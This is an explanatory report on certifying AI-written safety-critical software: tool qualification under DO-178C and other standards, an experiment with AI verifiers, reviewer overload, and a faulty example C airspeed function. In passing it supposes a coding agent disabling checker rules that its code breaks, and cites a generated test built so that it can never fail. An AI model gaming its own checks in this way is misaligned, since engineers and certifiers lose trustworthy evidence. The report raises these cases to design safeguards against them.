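It isn't clear whether better models will make more independent errors. In Nogueira and colleagues' results, the stronger models had more distinctive failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on multiple-choice questions, where pairs of more accurate models were more likely to choose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The two studies measured different things, and neither tested whether one model would catch another's misreading of a safety requirement.

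### An experiment with an AI verifier

Sion and April tested AI verification of AI-written code more directly. They used three small Python services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. Each had ten written requirements and a correct reference program. They wrote the first service themselves, and two models that weren't under test wrote the others.

The services came with 46 seeded faults in total, each a small change to the reference program that a basic set of visible tests missed and a hidden set caught. Before the main runs, Sion and April registered their methods and two hypotheses, so they couldn't choose the hypotheses to suit the results.

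In each of five runs per service, Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the specification and the visible tests, and wrote a program and its own tests. A verifier in a fresh context then wrote new tests. In the main arrangement, the verifier first wrote tests from the specification alone, and the researchers froze them. It then read the code and added more tests, using altered versions of the program that its earlier tests had failed to catch.

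| Tests written by | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | All 46 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first and then code | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
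| GPT-5.5, specification first and then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The first hypothesis was that the two-phase same-model verifier would find more faults than the builder's tests. For each fault, Sion and April compared how often each set of tests found it over the five runs. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on 1, and they tied on 34. If each of the 12 untied faults had been equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this uneven would have occurred about 0.6% of the time, which is the reported p-value of 0.006 after a correction for testing two hypotheses.

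The faults that accounted for the difference involved interactions between rules. In the payments service, a customer's program attaches a key to each payment so that a repeated request doesn't charge the customer twice. The key must be tied to the user, but one seeded fault tied it to the login session instead. The builder had written this part correctly in every run but had never tested it, so its tests would have missed the fault if a later change had introduced it.

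The specification-only phase also exposed unclear requirements. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the first service. In most of its runs, the same-model verifier produced questions about two of them, including whether an empty payment key was valid. The builder and the verifier that saw the code from the start produced neither question. On a certified project, such questions would go back to the people responsible for the requirements.

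### What limits the result

All the builder's final programs passed both the visible and the hidden tests, so the experiment measured how well each set of tests would catch faults that someone else had planted. It couldn't measure how often a verifier misreads a requirement in the same way as the builder, because the builder didn't misread any. Such common-mode failures are the main reason to doubt a same-model verifier.

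The experiment on faulty Python programs by Konstantinou and colleagues helps fill this gap because models had made the faults themselves. Starting a fresh conversation improved the tests here too, but the tests still missed three-quarters of the faults.

Some of the verifier's advantage may also have come from extra resources. The two-phase verifier used about 126,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on top of the builder's work, and it got feedback the builder never had. No builder got the same number of extra tokens to improve its own tests. The specification-only verifier had no such feedback and still found 90.6% of the faults, which suggests that the fresh reading also helped.

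The researchers' test program also had a defect. It called every test function without arguments, so any test written to run with several inputs failed, even on the correct reference program. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. They had excluded invalid tests from the fault counts, so the published percentages slightly understate the verifiers' performance. When they rescored the tests properly, the result for the first hypothesis became 11 faults to 0. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests actually expected the wrong behaviour.

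The defect came to light when a builder rejected a complaint from the verifier and correctly explained why the test had failed. In a real project where any failed test blocked a release, the two-phase verifier would have blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs, and in 8 even after rescoring. Someone has to sort the real faults from the bad tests, and an engineer who sees many false alarms may start to dismiss the real ones.

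GPT-5.5 found fewer faults than the same-model verifier on 13 of the 46 and more on none. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so this does not show that a different provider adds nothing. GPT-5.5 may have been worse at this task, and it used little more than half as many tokens. An experiment with GPT-5.5 as the builder and both models as verifiers would begin to separate the effect of using a different provider from that of using a weaker tester. Nogueira and colleagues' voting results are still evidence for mixing models.

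Very little of this carries over to Level A flight software. Each service had ten clear requirements and ran on an ordinary computer, with no sensors that could fail and no deadlines measured in milliseconds. Level A verification also requires someone independent to check the requirements, design and source code, in addition to testing. Even within the experiment, results depended on the service. On equipment loans, the builder and all three same-model verifiers found the same 14 of 15 faults in every run.

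### Finding more faults and earning credit

On the evidence so far, the same model checking the code in a fresh context probably finds more faults than the builder's own tests, even if a standard would not count it as independent. It also costs little to run, so a team has good reason to use it even if it earns no credit towards certification.

An engineer who approves 200 generated tests without reading them counts as independent under DO-178C, although the approval adds almost nothing. A language model doesn't become independent by finding most of the faults, but DO-178C does allow a tool to take the place of an independent person if its check is equivalent. Sion and April's experiment had no human verifier to compare the model with, so it can't show equivalence. To get certification credit, the team would also have to qualify the tool, which is difficult in itself.

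A more practical arrangement is to give the AI verifier to a second engineer. This engineer has the model write tests from the approved requirement, not the first engineer's prompt, before either the second engineer or the model sees the code. The second engineer then checks every expected result against the requirement and freezes the tests. The model does much of the labour, but the independence comes from the engineer, so the verification isn't actually independent if the engineer doesn't have time to check the tests properly.

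If the builder and the verifier use the same model, IEEE's rule on shared tools suggests also testing whether this makes the verifier miss the builder's errors. A team could collect requirements that its engineers or agents have misread in the past and give the verifier only the original wording. It would then run the verifier's tests on the programs that resulted from the misreadings and count how many of the programs pass. Sion and April leave for future work any experiments on tasks where the builder fails, so for now a team would have to measure this itself.

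## Must the AI tool be qualified, and how could a project submit its code today?

Safety standards have rules for people and rules for tools, and only the rules for tools can apply to a coding agent. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. Most projects don't qualify their compiler, for example, even though it could put a fault into the product, because they run the requirements-based tests on the object code it produces.

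Running a coding agent's code against a test suite, however large, isn't enough verification to avoid qualifying the agent. DO-178C also has six objectives for the source code itself, five of which apply from Level C upwards. The code must comply with the low-level requirements and the software architecture, trace to those requirements, conform to the coding standard, and be accurate and consistent, which covers problems such as overflow and uninitialised variables. At Levels A and B, it must also be verifiable. Engineers meet these objectives mainly by reading and analysing the code, and testing comes under separate objectives.

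None of the six objectives applies at Level D, which makes it the easiest place to start.

### How the standards classify tools

DO-178C classifies tools by the harm they could do. Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the flight software, because they could insert a fault. Criterion 3 covers tools that could fail to detect a fault, such as a program that checks code against the MISRA rules. Criterion 2 covers verification tools whose results the team also uses to justify dropping another activity. For instance, a team might use a tool to show that no calculation can overflow and then skip the overflow tests.

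The criterion and the software level together determine the tool qualification level (TQL), which runs from 1 (strictest) to 5. The table is based on the summary by Rapita Systems.

| What the tool could do | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1: insert a fault | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Criterion 2: miss a fault, where the team has dropped other work because of the tool | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
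| Criterion 3: miss a fault | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A companion document, DO-330, defines the work required at each level. According to AdaCore, which sells compilers and verification tools, DO-330 is independent of any one industry, and each field that adopts it sets its own criteria. At TQL-1, the tool's developer needs much the same evidence for the tool as for Level A flight software, including requirements, a design, traceable code and MC/DC. At TQL-5, the team that uses the tool writes down what it needs the tool to do and shows that the tool does it, which doesn't require knowing how the tool works inside.

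ISO 26262, the standard for cars, rates a tool on its impact and its error detection. Tool impact is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce a fault into the product nor miss one, and TI2 otherwise. Tool error detection is TD1 if there is high confidence that the rest of the process will prevent or catch the tool's mistakes, TD2 if confidence is medium, and TD3 if it is lower. Together, the two ratings determine the tool confidence level. Tools rated TI1 or TD1 are at TCL1 and need no qualification. A TI2 tool is at TCL2 if its error detection is TD2, and at TCL3 if it is TD3. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL D, the standard most strongly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard.

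IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, sorts software tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, generate nothing that contributes to the executable program. T2 tools help with testing or verification, so they can miss a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, generate output that contributes to the executable program. A tool's class depends on what it does, whether or not anyone checks its output.

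Here is how a coding agent that writes C for a safety function would come out.

| Standard | The team fully verifies the agent's code | The team relies on the code without full verification |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | No qualification | Criterion 1: TQL-1 at Level A, down to TQL-4 at Level D |
| ISO 26262 | TI2 and TD1, so TCL1: no qualification | TI2 and TD3, so TCL3: the most demanding level |
| IEC 61508 | T3: verification is the main argument that any faults from the tool are under control | T3: the team needs evidence that the tool conforms to its specification |

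The IEC 61508 row is the least certain. For a T3 tool, the standard requires evidence that the tool conforms to its specification or documentation. Without that evidence, the developer needs effective measures to control failures that the tool's faults might cause. Only the second option is realistic for a coding agent, and an assessor would have to decide whether thorough verification counts as such a measure. A team could plausibly argue that a model that completes lines as someone types is just a text editor, in class T1, because an engineer accepts every line. That argument is much less plausible for an agent that writes 2,000 lines overnight.

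An agent that writes tests instead of code is classified differently, because a bad test can miss a fault but can't insert one into the aircraft. If nobody reviews its tests, the agent would come under Criterion 3 of DO-178C and need only TQL-5, even at Level A. The same would apply to a model that reviews code in place of an engineer, provided the team didn't drop other work because of its reviews. The tool qualification level required for an AI reviewer at Level A is thus four levels lower than for an AI programmer, which is reasonable as long as the other checks are still in place.

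Agents also run tools of their own. If a MISRA checker replaces part of a human review, the team has to qualify the checker. An agent with access to the checker's settings could turn off a rule that its code breaks, so the team should do the final run in an environment that the agent can't change. The same goes for coverage measurements.

### What a qualified code generator has

Some tools that write code meet the strictest qualification level. The best known is SCADE KCG, a commercial tool that generates C from models written in Scade, a small, formally defined language. A team that uses a qualified generator can skip most of the review and low-level testing of the generated code, but it still has to verify the model and test the final program.

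Suppose an engineer uses Scade to model the drone's warning that another aircraft is 500 metres away or closer. The model compares the distance with 500 using a "less than or equal" operator, which has only one meaning in the language. A requirement for the tool can therefore state what the generated C must do, and a tester can check it. The language has a limited number of constructs, so a test suite can cover all of them and the main ways of combining them. The generator also produces the same C from the same model every time. Qualification covers only the translation, so if the engineer chose "less than" by mistake, the generator would reproduce the mistake.

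A coding agent starts from an English sentence, and no document defines the correct C for every English sentence. The closest thing to a tool requirement would be that the code must do what the sentence means. To check that, someone has to compare the code with the sentence, which is the review that qualification is supposed to make unnecessary. An FAA report on qualifying development tools under DO-178B includes guidance on judging whether a tool's operational requirements are acceptable, and a general-purpose coding agent would already have trouble meeting that standard.

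### Would a frozen model qualify?

Engineers more often object that language models are not deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. Charrier (2026), of the software company Wind River, discussed this in *AI-Based Tooling* at a June 2026 London workshop of the ELISA Project, which works on using Linux in safety-critical systems. Charrier argued that AI results are probabilistic and so don't fit the predictability that qualification requires, and concluded that a human must stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes. According to the ELISA Project, the working assumption in the meantime was to use AI but claim no credit for its output.

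A team can remove the causes of this variation. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a program normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. The team can set the program to always take the most probable token instead. The team would also need a fixed copy of the model on its own computers. It would have to control the order of the arithmetic, because rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. The project files and the output of the agent's tools would have to be identical on every run too. A team can do all this with an open-weight model, but not with most commercial models, because customers can't keep a copy.

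DO-178B allowed qualification only for deterministic tools, defined as those that produce the same output for the same input in the same environment. A frozen model would meet this old definition. FAA guidance from 2003 warned against reading the definition too strictly. It emphasized being able to determine whether the output was correct, and allowed a tool's outputs to vary if all of them were correct.

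Repeatability doesn't help much with correctness. If a frozen model turns the drone's requirement into `metres < 500`, it will make the same mistake every time. Repeatability does let the team reproduce a fault and be sure that the model it tested is the model it uses. But "within 500 metres" and "500 metres away or closer" are different inputs, and a correct answer to one doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the other. Testing the tool on a few thousand requirements has the same problem as testing a program on a few thousand inputs.

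The stricter TQLs also require evidence about how the tool was built. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), one reason this is hard for neural networks is that nobody can trace their weights to requirements. The FAA was writing about networks that run on aircraft, but the same difficulty would affect a network used as a development tool. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) calls DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells AI-assisted process tools, so he had no commercial reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

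Non-determinism is therefore a real but secondary obstacle. A frozen model might conceivably qualify at TQL-5 for a narrow checking job, such as flagging requirements that have no test for abnormal inputs. The team would then have to answer another question Charrier raised, whether anyone can estimate the number of false positives and false negatives. Nicola Di Miscio argued at the same workshop that teams should tune AI reviewers to miss as little as possible, even if that causes more false alarms. For tools that write code, it is probably more promising to leave the model unqualified and check its output with a qualified tool, such as a prover.

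### What the authorities have said

EASA (2026) came closest to a direct answer in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. It proposed a risk-based filter to decide when AI tools in approved organisations need qualification. Tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need it. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

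This is nearly the DO-178C rule, but the word "independently" may make it stricter. At Level C, DO-178C lets developers review their own source code, and a team that did so might not satisfy EASA's wording. The wording comes from a discussion paper, so an applicant can't rely on it as a rule, but it suggests that EASA doesn't object in principle to code from an unqualified AI tool.

EASA's larger AI documents mostly cover AI systems in operation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of its AI Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. The announced additions for these systems cover reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which the human user may be remote or absent. The announcement doesn't mention AI that writes conventional source code.

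The FAA has published less on this. In its roadmap, it acknowledges that its existing rules didn't anticipate AI as a development tool, but considers them general enough to apply. It holds companies responsible for their products and for demonstrating compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The FAA also named the use of language models in software development, testing and traceability as a high research priority. It noted that models can invent material, and that people make mistakes in these activities too.

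This leaves applicants without AI-specific instructions. *BWB and AI*, a mid-2026 article by JDA Solutions about an aircraft designed with the help of AI, found no FAA rule or advisory circular on the subject. JDA expected the agency to treat AI output as ordinary design data. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) is an interim policy for the agency's own employees and contractors and does not instruct applicants.

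Outside aviation, the document to watch is ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, a technical specification in several parts. Part 3, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI, the British standards body, lists the use of AI to design, develop and verify safety functions within its scope. The ELISA Project's *AI-based Tooling*, slides from the London workshop, mentions a draft appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. If that appendix stays in the final version, assessors of industrial equipment would have something specific to work from. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project notice for Part 1, describes it as a companion to the existing functional safety standards, so it wouldn't replace IEC 61508.

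### A submission today

A project can submit AI-written code now without qualifying the agent, if it verifies the code as if a person had written it. Suppose the drone company wants approval for its warning function at Level B.

The company first describes the agent in its Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, the document in which an applicant tells the authority how it will meet DO-178C. The plan would state which activities the agent performs, who verifies each kind of output, and why the agent does not need to be qualified. Seres likewise recommends that any use of a language model go into the project's assurance plan. It is much better to settle disagreements with the authority at this stage than after the agent has written 50,000 lines, because a rejected plan sets the company back only a few weeks.

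The FAA's *AC 20-115D* lets some applicants keep using processes that the agency accepted under older versions of the standard. Its conditions refer to the previously accepted development processes and environment, so a company that has since handed its programming to an agent would struggle to claim that nothing significant has changed.

People at the company then approve the low-level requirements before the agent writes any code. The agent receives the approved text and must stop and ask if something is missing. An engineer directs the work and accepts the result, which makes that engineer the developer. A second person reviews the code against the six source code objectives, and the team tests the program against its requirements. The final test and coverage runs use qualified tools that the agent can't modify.

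DO-178C doesn't prescribe records specifically for language models, but the following would answer most of an assessor's likely questions.

| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, provider and settings | Finding other code from the same model if a fault turns up |
| The agent program, its instructions and the tools it could run | Showing that it couldn't change the checks |
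| Each prompt, with the version of the requirement and the files supplied | Showing that the agent worked from the approved requirement |
| Which code the agent wrote and which engineer accepted it | Establishing who the developer was, and so who could verify it |
| Review findings, the changes that followed and the time spent | Showing that somebody really verified the output |

Seres also asks teams to make every AI-generated item traceable and to track its review status. Otherwise they can lose track of which requirements, tests and documents came from a model. His example is a generated test that calls the function under test to get its expected result, so it can never fail. Unless someone has marked that test as AI-written and awaiting review, it looks like any other test.

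Under DO-178C, the team must be able to rebuild the executable program from the archived source code, which works the same way whoever wrote the source. The team doesn't need to be able to regenerate the source from the prompts, and a human programmer wouldn't write exactly the same code twice either. This is another reason non-determinism matters less than people think when the team verifies the output.

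At the end, the company submits the plan, an index of the exact software configuration, and a summary of what it did and where it departed from the plan. The FAA decides how involved to be during the project. *AC 20-115C* (2013), an earlier edition of the FAA's guidance, states that the applicant must produce the evidence no matter how much of it the agency reviews.

An agent could also draft most of these documents, but this is risky. At the London workshop, Nicole Pappler warned that it is now easy to produce a plausible safety manual of 20 or 30 pages that doesn't cover the right assumptions. Another speaker told the audience to disregard a cost comparison on his slides because the AI search tool he had used to prepare them had made up a figure.

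For a car, the equivalent record is an evaluation of the tool under ISO 26262. The team would describe how it uses the agent, list the mistakes the agent could make, and identify the review or test that would catch each one. The TD1 rating depends on that list, so it is wrong if nothing in the process would catch an invented requirement or a missing timeout.

### No public precedent

There is no public case of an authority or assessor approving safety-critical code written by a language model. Such approvals may still have happened, because companies rarely publish their certification files, and a supplier whose engineers used an AI assistant and then verified everything normally would have little reason to announce it.

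The closest public examples are trials. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant that nine developers at the car parts supplier AUMOVIO used for two weeks on active production projects. For each function, the model received the interface, the documentation, the full text of the linked requirements and any design diagram. Developers could generate code, edit it, or use a separate command to check any code against the company's rules.

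The developers reported using the checking command most, including on code they had written themselves. Zinovyeva and colleagues had let developers run it directly because a check that the agent can skip isn't reliable. They argue that this preserves independence, but it does so only in a limited sense. The developer controls the check, but the same rules were also in the model's instructions, and simple pattern matching can't tell whether a function meets its requirement. The researchers accept that production use would need established checking tools. In the trial, engineers on real safety projects found the assistant useful, but nobody submitted its output for approval as part of the study.

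The first applicant to openly submit AI-written code will probably spend more time in meetings with the authority than the agent saves, but later applicants would benefit from the precedent. A small Level D function with complete requirements would be a sensible first case. The FAA's general advice on introducing AI is also to start with lower-risk applications.

### Can reviewers keep up?

This route depends on people verifying what the agent writes. A common rule of thumb is that a careful reviewer can read 100 to 200 lines of code an hour. An agent can write 10,000 lines in a day, which would take one reviewer 50 to 100 hours to read, not counting any tests.

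The best evidence on what happens under such pressure comes from ordinary business software. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. They examined 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

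| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests that any human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. If the percentages and the growth in volume share roughly the same starting point, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two-thirds, while the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

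He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature. They received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval. For a business application, the company may have made a good trade. But these measures wouldn't detect a fault that shows up once in a million hours, and He and colleagues warn that the measures miss defects and incidents.

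The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects with between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter. Human review generally declined as signs of AI automation increased, and reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change. AI-written changes typically had a review rate about 8 points lower than other changes, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor appropriate weight. That suggests the difference comes more from who submits the changes than from the use of AI.

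*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) compared how much developers used AI for review with how much difficulty they had with the volume of code to review. It found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty. Interviews suggested that reviewers may turn to AI because they are already overloaded.

A certified project can't respond as He and colleagues' company did. If nobody verifies some of the agent's code, the agent needs qualification, and at Level A that means TQL-1, which no language model can realistically reach. Approving the code without checking it is more dangerous because the paperwork looks complete. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) lists both over-reliance on language models and rejecting them without good reason among the main risks in engineering safety-critical systems.

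A team can avoid overloading its reviewers by having the agent start a new function only when someone has time to review the last one. This gives up much of the agent's speed, but the loss may be smaller than it seems, because if programming takes a fifth of a project's hours, even instant programming would save only a fifth. Engineers could spend the hours they save on reviewing, provided managers don't cut the team instead.

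The team should also measure whether the reviews work. It can plant known faults in some of the agent's code, such as a wrong limit or a missing check for failed sensors, count how many the reviewers find, and then remove the rest. A reviewer who approves `metres < 500` when the requirement is 500 metres or closer hasn't verified that function, and a project with many such approvals can't justify leaving its agent unqualified.

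## Where would a generated function fail review?

A reviewer would obviously look for a wrong limit such as `metres < 500`. Other faults are harder to spot because the code gives the right answer in every test and may even look unusually careful. The example below contains five such faults. It is fictional, not real model output, and most functions of this length would have fewer.

Suppose an aircraft has two airspeed sensors, and its software must choose the value that other functions use. The safety assessment puts this software at Level A. Other code reads the sensors and marks a reading invalid if it is below 0 or above 450 knots. A coding agent receives three low-level requirements:

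- **R1:** If both readings are valid and differ by at most 10 knots, output their mean.
- **R2:** If exactly one reading is valid, output it.
- **R3:** Otherwise, hold the last output and set a fault flag.

The agent writes this function in C:

```c
#include <math.h>
#include <stdbool.h>
#include <stdlib.h>

#define HISTORY 8
typedef struct { float knots; bool valid; } Reading;

static float *history = NULL;
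static int latest = 0;

float select_airspeed(const Reading *a, const Reading *b, bool *fault)
{
    float out;

    if (a == NULL || b == NULL || fault == NULL) {
        return 0.0f;
    }
    if (history == NULL) {
        history = calloc(HISTORY, sizeof(float));
    }
    out = history[latest];
    *fault = false;

    if (a->valid && b->valid && fabsf(a->knots - b->knots) <= 10.0f) {
        out = (a->knots + b->knots) / 2.0f;
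    } else if (a->valid != b->valid) {
        out = a->valid ? a->knots : b->knots;
    } else {
        *fault = true;
    }

    if (out > 400.0f) {
        out = 400.0f;
    }
    latest = (latest + 1) % HISTORY;
    history[latest] = out;
    return out;
}
```

A test program then calls the function six times in a row.

| Test | Sensor A | Sensor B | Expected output | Fault flag | Requirement |
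|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 254 | 252 | Clear | R1 |
| 2 | 250 | 260 | 255 | Clear | R1 |
| 3 | 250 | Invalid | 250 | Clear | R2 |
| 4 | Invalid | 262 | 262 | Clear | R2 |
| 5 | 250 | 261 | 262 | Set | R3 |
| 6 | Invalid | Invalid | 262 | Set | R3 |

All six tests pass, and a typical agent run would stop at this point. Each requirement has two tests, the suite checks both sides of the 10-knot limit, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on the longest decision that implements the requirements.

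The generated function would fail a certification review for the reasons shown in the table. DO-178C numbers its objectives by table, so A-5.4 is the fourth objective in table A-5.

| Problem | What finds it | Unmet objective | Would more tests like these find it? | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output never exceeds 400 knots | Tracing the code to requirements; coverage analysis | A-5.1 and A-5.5: source code complies with the low-level requirements and traces to them | Only with readings above 400 | Code, plus a test at high speed |
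| The held value is 0 at power-up | Requirements review | A-4.2: low-level requirements are accurate and consistent | No | Requirement first, then code and tests |
| A value that isn't a number can reach the output | Source code review; robustness tests | A-5.6: source code is accurate and consistent; A-6.4: object code is robust | No | Requirement, code and tests |
| A null-pointer check never triggers | Coverage analysis | A-7.5 to A-7.7: tests achieve structural coverage | No | Code |
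| The function takes memory from the heap | Automatic check of coding rules | A-5.4: source code conforms to standards | No | Code |

### The limit of 400 knots

Near the end, the function replaces any output above 400 knots with 400. None of the three requirements includes such a limit, so a reviewer who traces each line to a requirement will find it. A coverage tool will also flag it, because no test output exceeded 262 knots and the line `out = 400.0f` never ran.

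The limit is dangerous, even though it looks like a sensible precaution. If both sensors read 430 knots, R1 requires an output of 430, but the function outputs 400 and leaves the fault flag clear. An overspeed warning set at 420 knots and based on this output would never sound.

A hundred more tests at ordinary speeds would miss this problem, but a tester who knew that valid readings go up to 450 would probably try one near the top of that range and see the function fail. Of the five problems, requirements-based tests are most likely to expose this one.

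The reviewer should have the limit removed. Adding a test that expects 400 for a reading of 430 would be the quickest way to close the coverage gap, but it would turn the fault into approved behaviour. A limit can be legitimate if somebody has a reason for it and records it as a derived requirement. *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* gives scaling limits in fixed-point arithmetic as an example.

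### Nothing to hold at power-up

R3 assumes there is a last output, but there isn't one if both sensors are invalid on the first call after power-up. `calloc` fills new memory with zeros, so the software outputs 0 knots and sets the fault flag.

This may be harmless on the ground, but a power interruption could restart the computer in flight, and a stall warning that ignored the fault flag would then act on an airspeed of zero. The coverage report does not show the problem, because tests 5 and 6 both run the code for R3.

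More tests can't settle this either, because no requirement gives an expected result. The people who extend R3 need to know which functions use the airspeed and what each does with a zero. They might decide that zero with a fault flag is acceptable, in which case the code would stay as it is but would have a requirement and a test that cover it.

### A reading that is not a number

In C, an undefined calculation produces a special value called NaN, short for "not a number". GNU's *Infinity and NaN*, part of a manual for C's standard functions, gives the square root of −1 as an example. Software that calculates airspeed can easily produce a NaN, because it takes the square root of a pressure difference, and a faulty sensor may report a difference that is slightly negative.

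According to GNU, NaN is not less than, equal to or greater than anything, including itself. The screening code checks whether a reading is below 0 or above 450. Both comparisons are false for NaN, so the reading stays marked as valid.

If the other sensor is also valid, the difference between the readings is NaN, so the comparison with 10 is false, and the function holds the last output and sets the fault flag. This result is safe only by luck. If the other sensor is invalid, the function outputs and stores NaN without setting the fault flag. If both sensors then become invalid, R3 makes the function hold the NaN. A stall warning that checks whether the airspeed is below some limit will stay silent, because that comparison is also false.

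The function does what R2 states, so a reviewer who only compares the code with the requirement may approve it. But the objective for accurate and consistent source code also covers floating-point arithmetic, according to *Relation to safety standards*, a page by AbsInt, which sells analysis tools. A robustness test with NaN as the input would also expose the problem, though someone must first decide what "valid" means.

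MISRA C prohibits calculations that produce infinities or NaNs without the program detecting them (Directive 4.15 in SciTools' list of the current rules, *MISRA C 2025*). Not all automatic checkers cover this directive. SciTools' checker supports 207 of the 223 MISRA guidelines, but not this one.

MathWorks' *MISRA C:2023 D4.15* describes a checker that supports the directive if an engineer switches on the right option. The checker reports a computed value that the code passes to another function without checking it. The airspeed function instead reads its NaN from a structure and returns it, so the checker might report nothing. MathWorks recommends C's `isfinite()` for the repair, because testing only for NaN lets infinity through.

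### A check that never triggers

The function first checks whether any of its three pointers is null, meaning it points to nothing. Every caller in this aircraft passes the addresses of fixed variables, so the check never finds a null pointer and `return 0.0f` never runs.

Many programmers add such checks out of habit, and they are usually a good idea in ordinary software, but in certified software they create work. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* explains that defensive code isn't extraneous if it meets a requirement, and isn't deactivated because it is supposed to run when an input is abnormal. The developer therefore has to justify each unexecuted check, which can lead to difficult discussions with the authority. The check in the airspeed function is even harder to justify, because no requirement calls for it.

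Running more tests through the real callers won't cover code that no input can reach. Chen ran 1,000 random tests on TCAS, a small C program that contains such code. Statement coverage reached 91.18% after 100 tests, stayed there until 450, and ended at 98.53%, and no number of further tests would have brought it to 100%.

A tester could call the airspeed function directly with a null pointer and record 0 as the expected result, but that test would earn no certification credit because it was written from the code.

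The null check is also wrong. If a pointer to a sensor reading were null, the function would return 0 knots and leave the fault flag unchanged, so the aircraft could get a false airspeed with no warning. The error went unnoticed because nobody had specified what the check should do.

AdaCore discusses a similar case, a procedure that swaps two elements of an array and does nothing if either position is out of range. Doing nothing is a design decision, so it needs a derived requirement. AdaCore prefers to make the caller responsible for valid inputs and to write that condition into the interface, so that reviewers and tools can check every call. The airspeed function could avoid the null case more simply by taking the readings themselves instead of pointers to them.

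### Memory from the heap

The heap is a pool of memory from which a program requests blocks while it runs. On its first call, the function requests enough for eight outputs. If no memory is left, `calloc` returns a null pointer. The code doesn't check for this, although it checks three other pointers that can't be null, so the function will probably crash when it reads from that pointer. A desktop computer practically never runs out of memory during a small test, so the tests would keep passing.

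MISRA C prohibits heap allocation in both Directive 4.12 and Rule 21.3, and an automatic checker finds the violation in seconds. MathWorks lists the usual dangers of heap allocation, such as using memory after releasing it or reading memory before initializing it. This function avoids both because it never releases the block and `calloc` fills it with zeros. MathWorks also advises programmers to handle failed allocations, which this function doesn't do.

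The function doesn't need the buffer because it uses only the most recent output, which one ordinary variable could hold. An agent might add a buffer because similar programs use one to smooth their readings, but smoothing isn't a requirement here.

### The repaired function

Before anyone changes the code, the people responsible for the requirements have to resolve the questions about power-up and NaN. Suppose they add two derived requirements, and the safety assessors accept them:

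- **R0:** A reading is valid only if its valid flag is set and its value is a finite number.
- **R4:** From power-up until the first output under R1 or R2, output 0 and set both the fault flag and a no-data flag.

The code can then be shorter:

```c
#include <math.h>
#include <stdbool.h>

typedef struct { float knots; bool valid; } Reading;
typedef struct { float knots; bool fault; bool no_data; } Airspeed;

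static bool usable(Reading r)
{
    return r.valid && (isfinite(r.knots) != 0);       /* R0 */
}

Airspeed select_airspeed(Reading a, Reading b)
{
    static Airspeed out = { 0.0f, true, true };       /* R4 */
    const bool a_ok = usable(a);
    const bool b_ok = usable(b);

    if (a_ok && b_ok && (fabsf(a.knots - b.knots) <= 10.0f)) {
        out.knots = (a.knots + b.knots) / 2.0f;       /* R1 */
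        out.fault = false;
        out.no_data = false;
    } else if (a_ok != b_ok) {
        out.knots = a_ok ? a.knots : b.knots;         /* R2 */
        out.fault = false;
        out.no_data = false;
    } else {
        out.fault = true;                             /* R3 */
    }
    return out;
}
```

The variable `out` keeps its value between calls, so R3 only has to set the fault flag. The function no longer has the limit, the null-pointer check or the buffer. The original six tests still pass with the no-data flag clear, and four more tests follow.

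| Test | Sensor A | Sensor B | Expected output | Flags set | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
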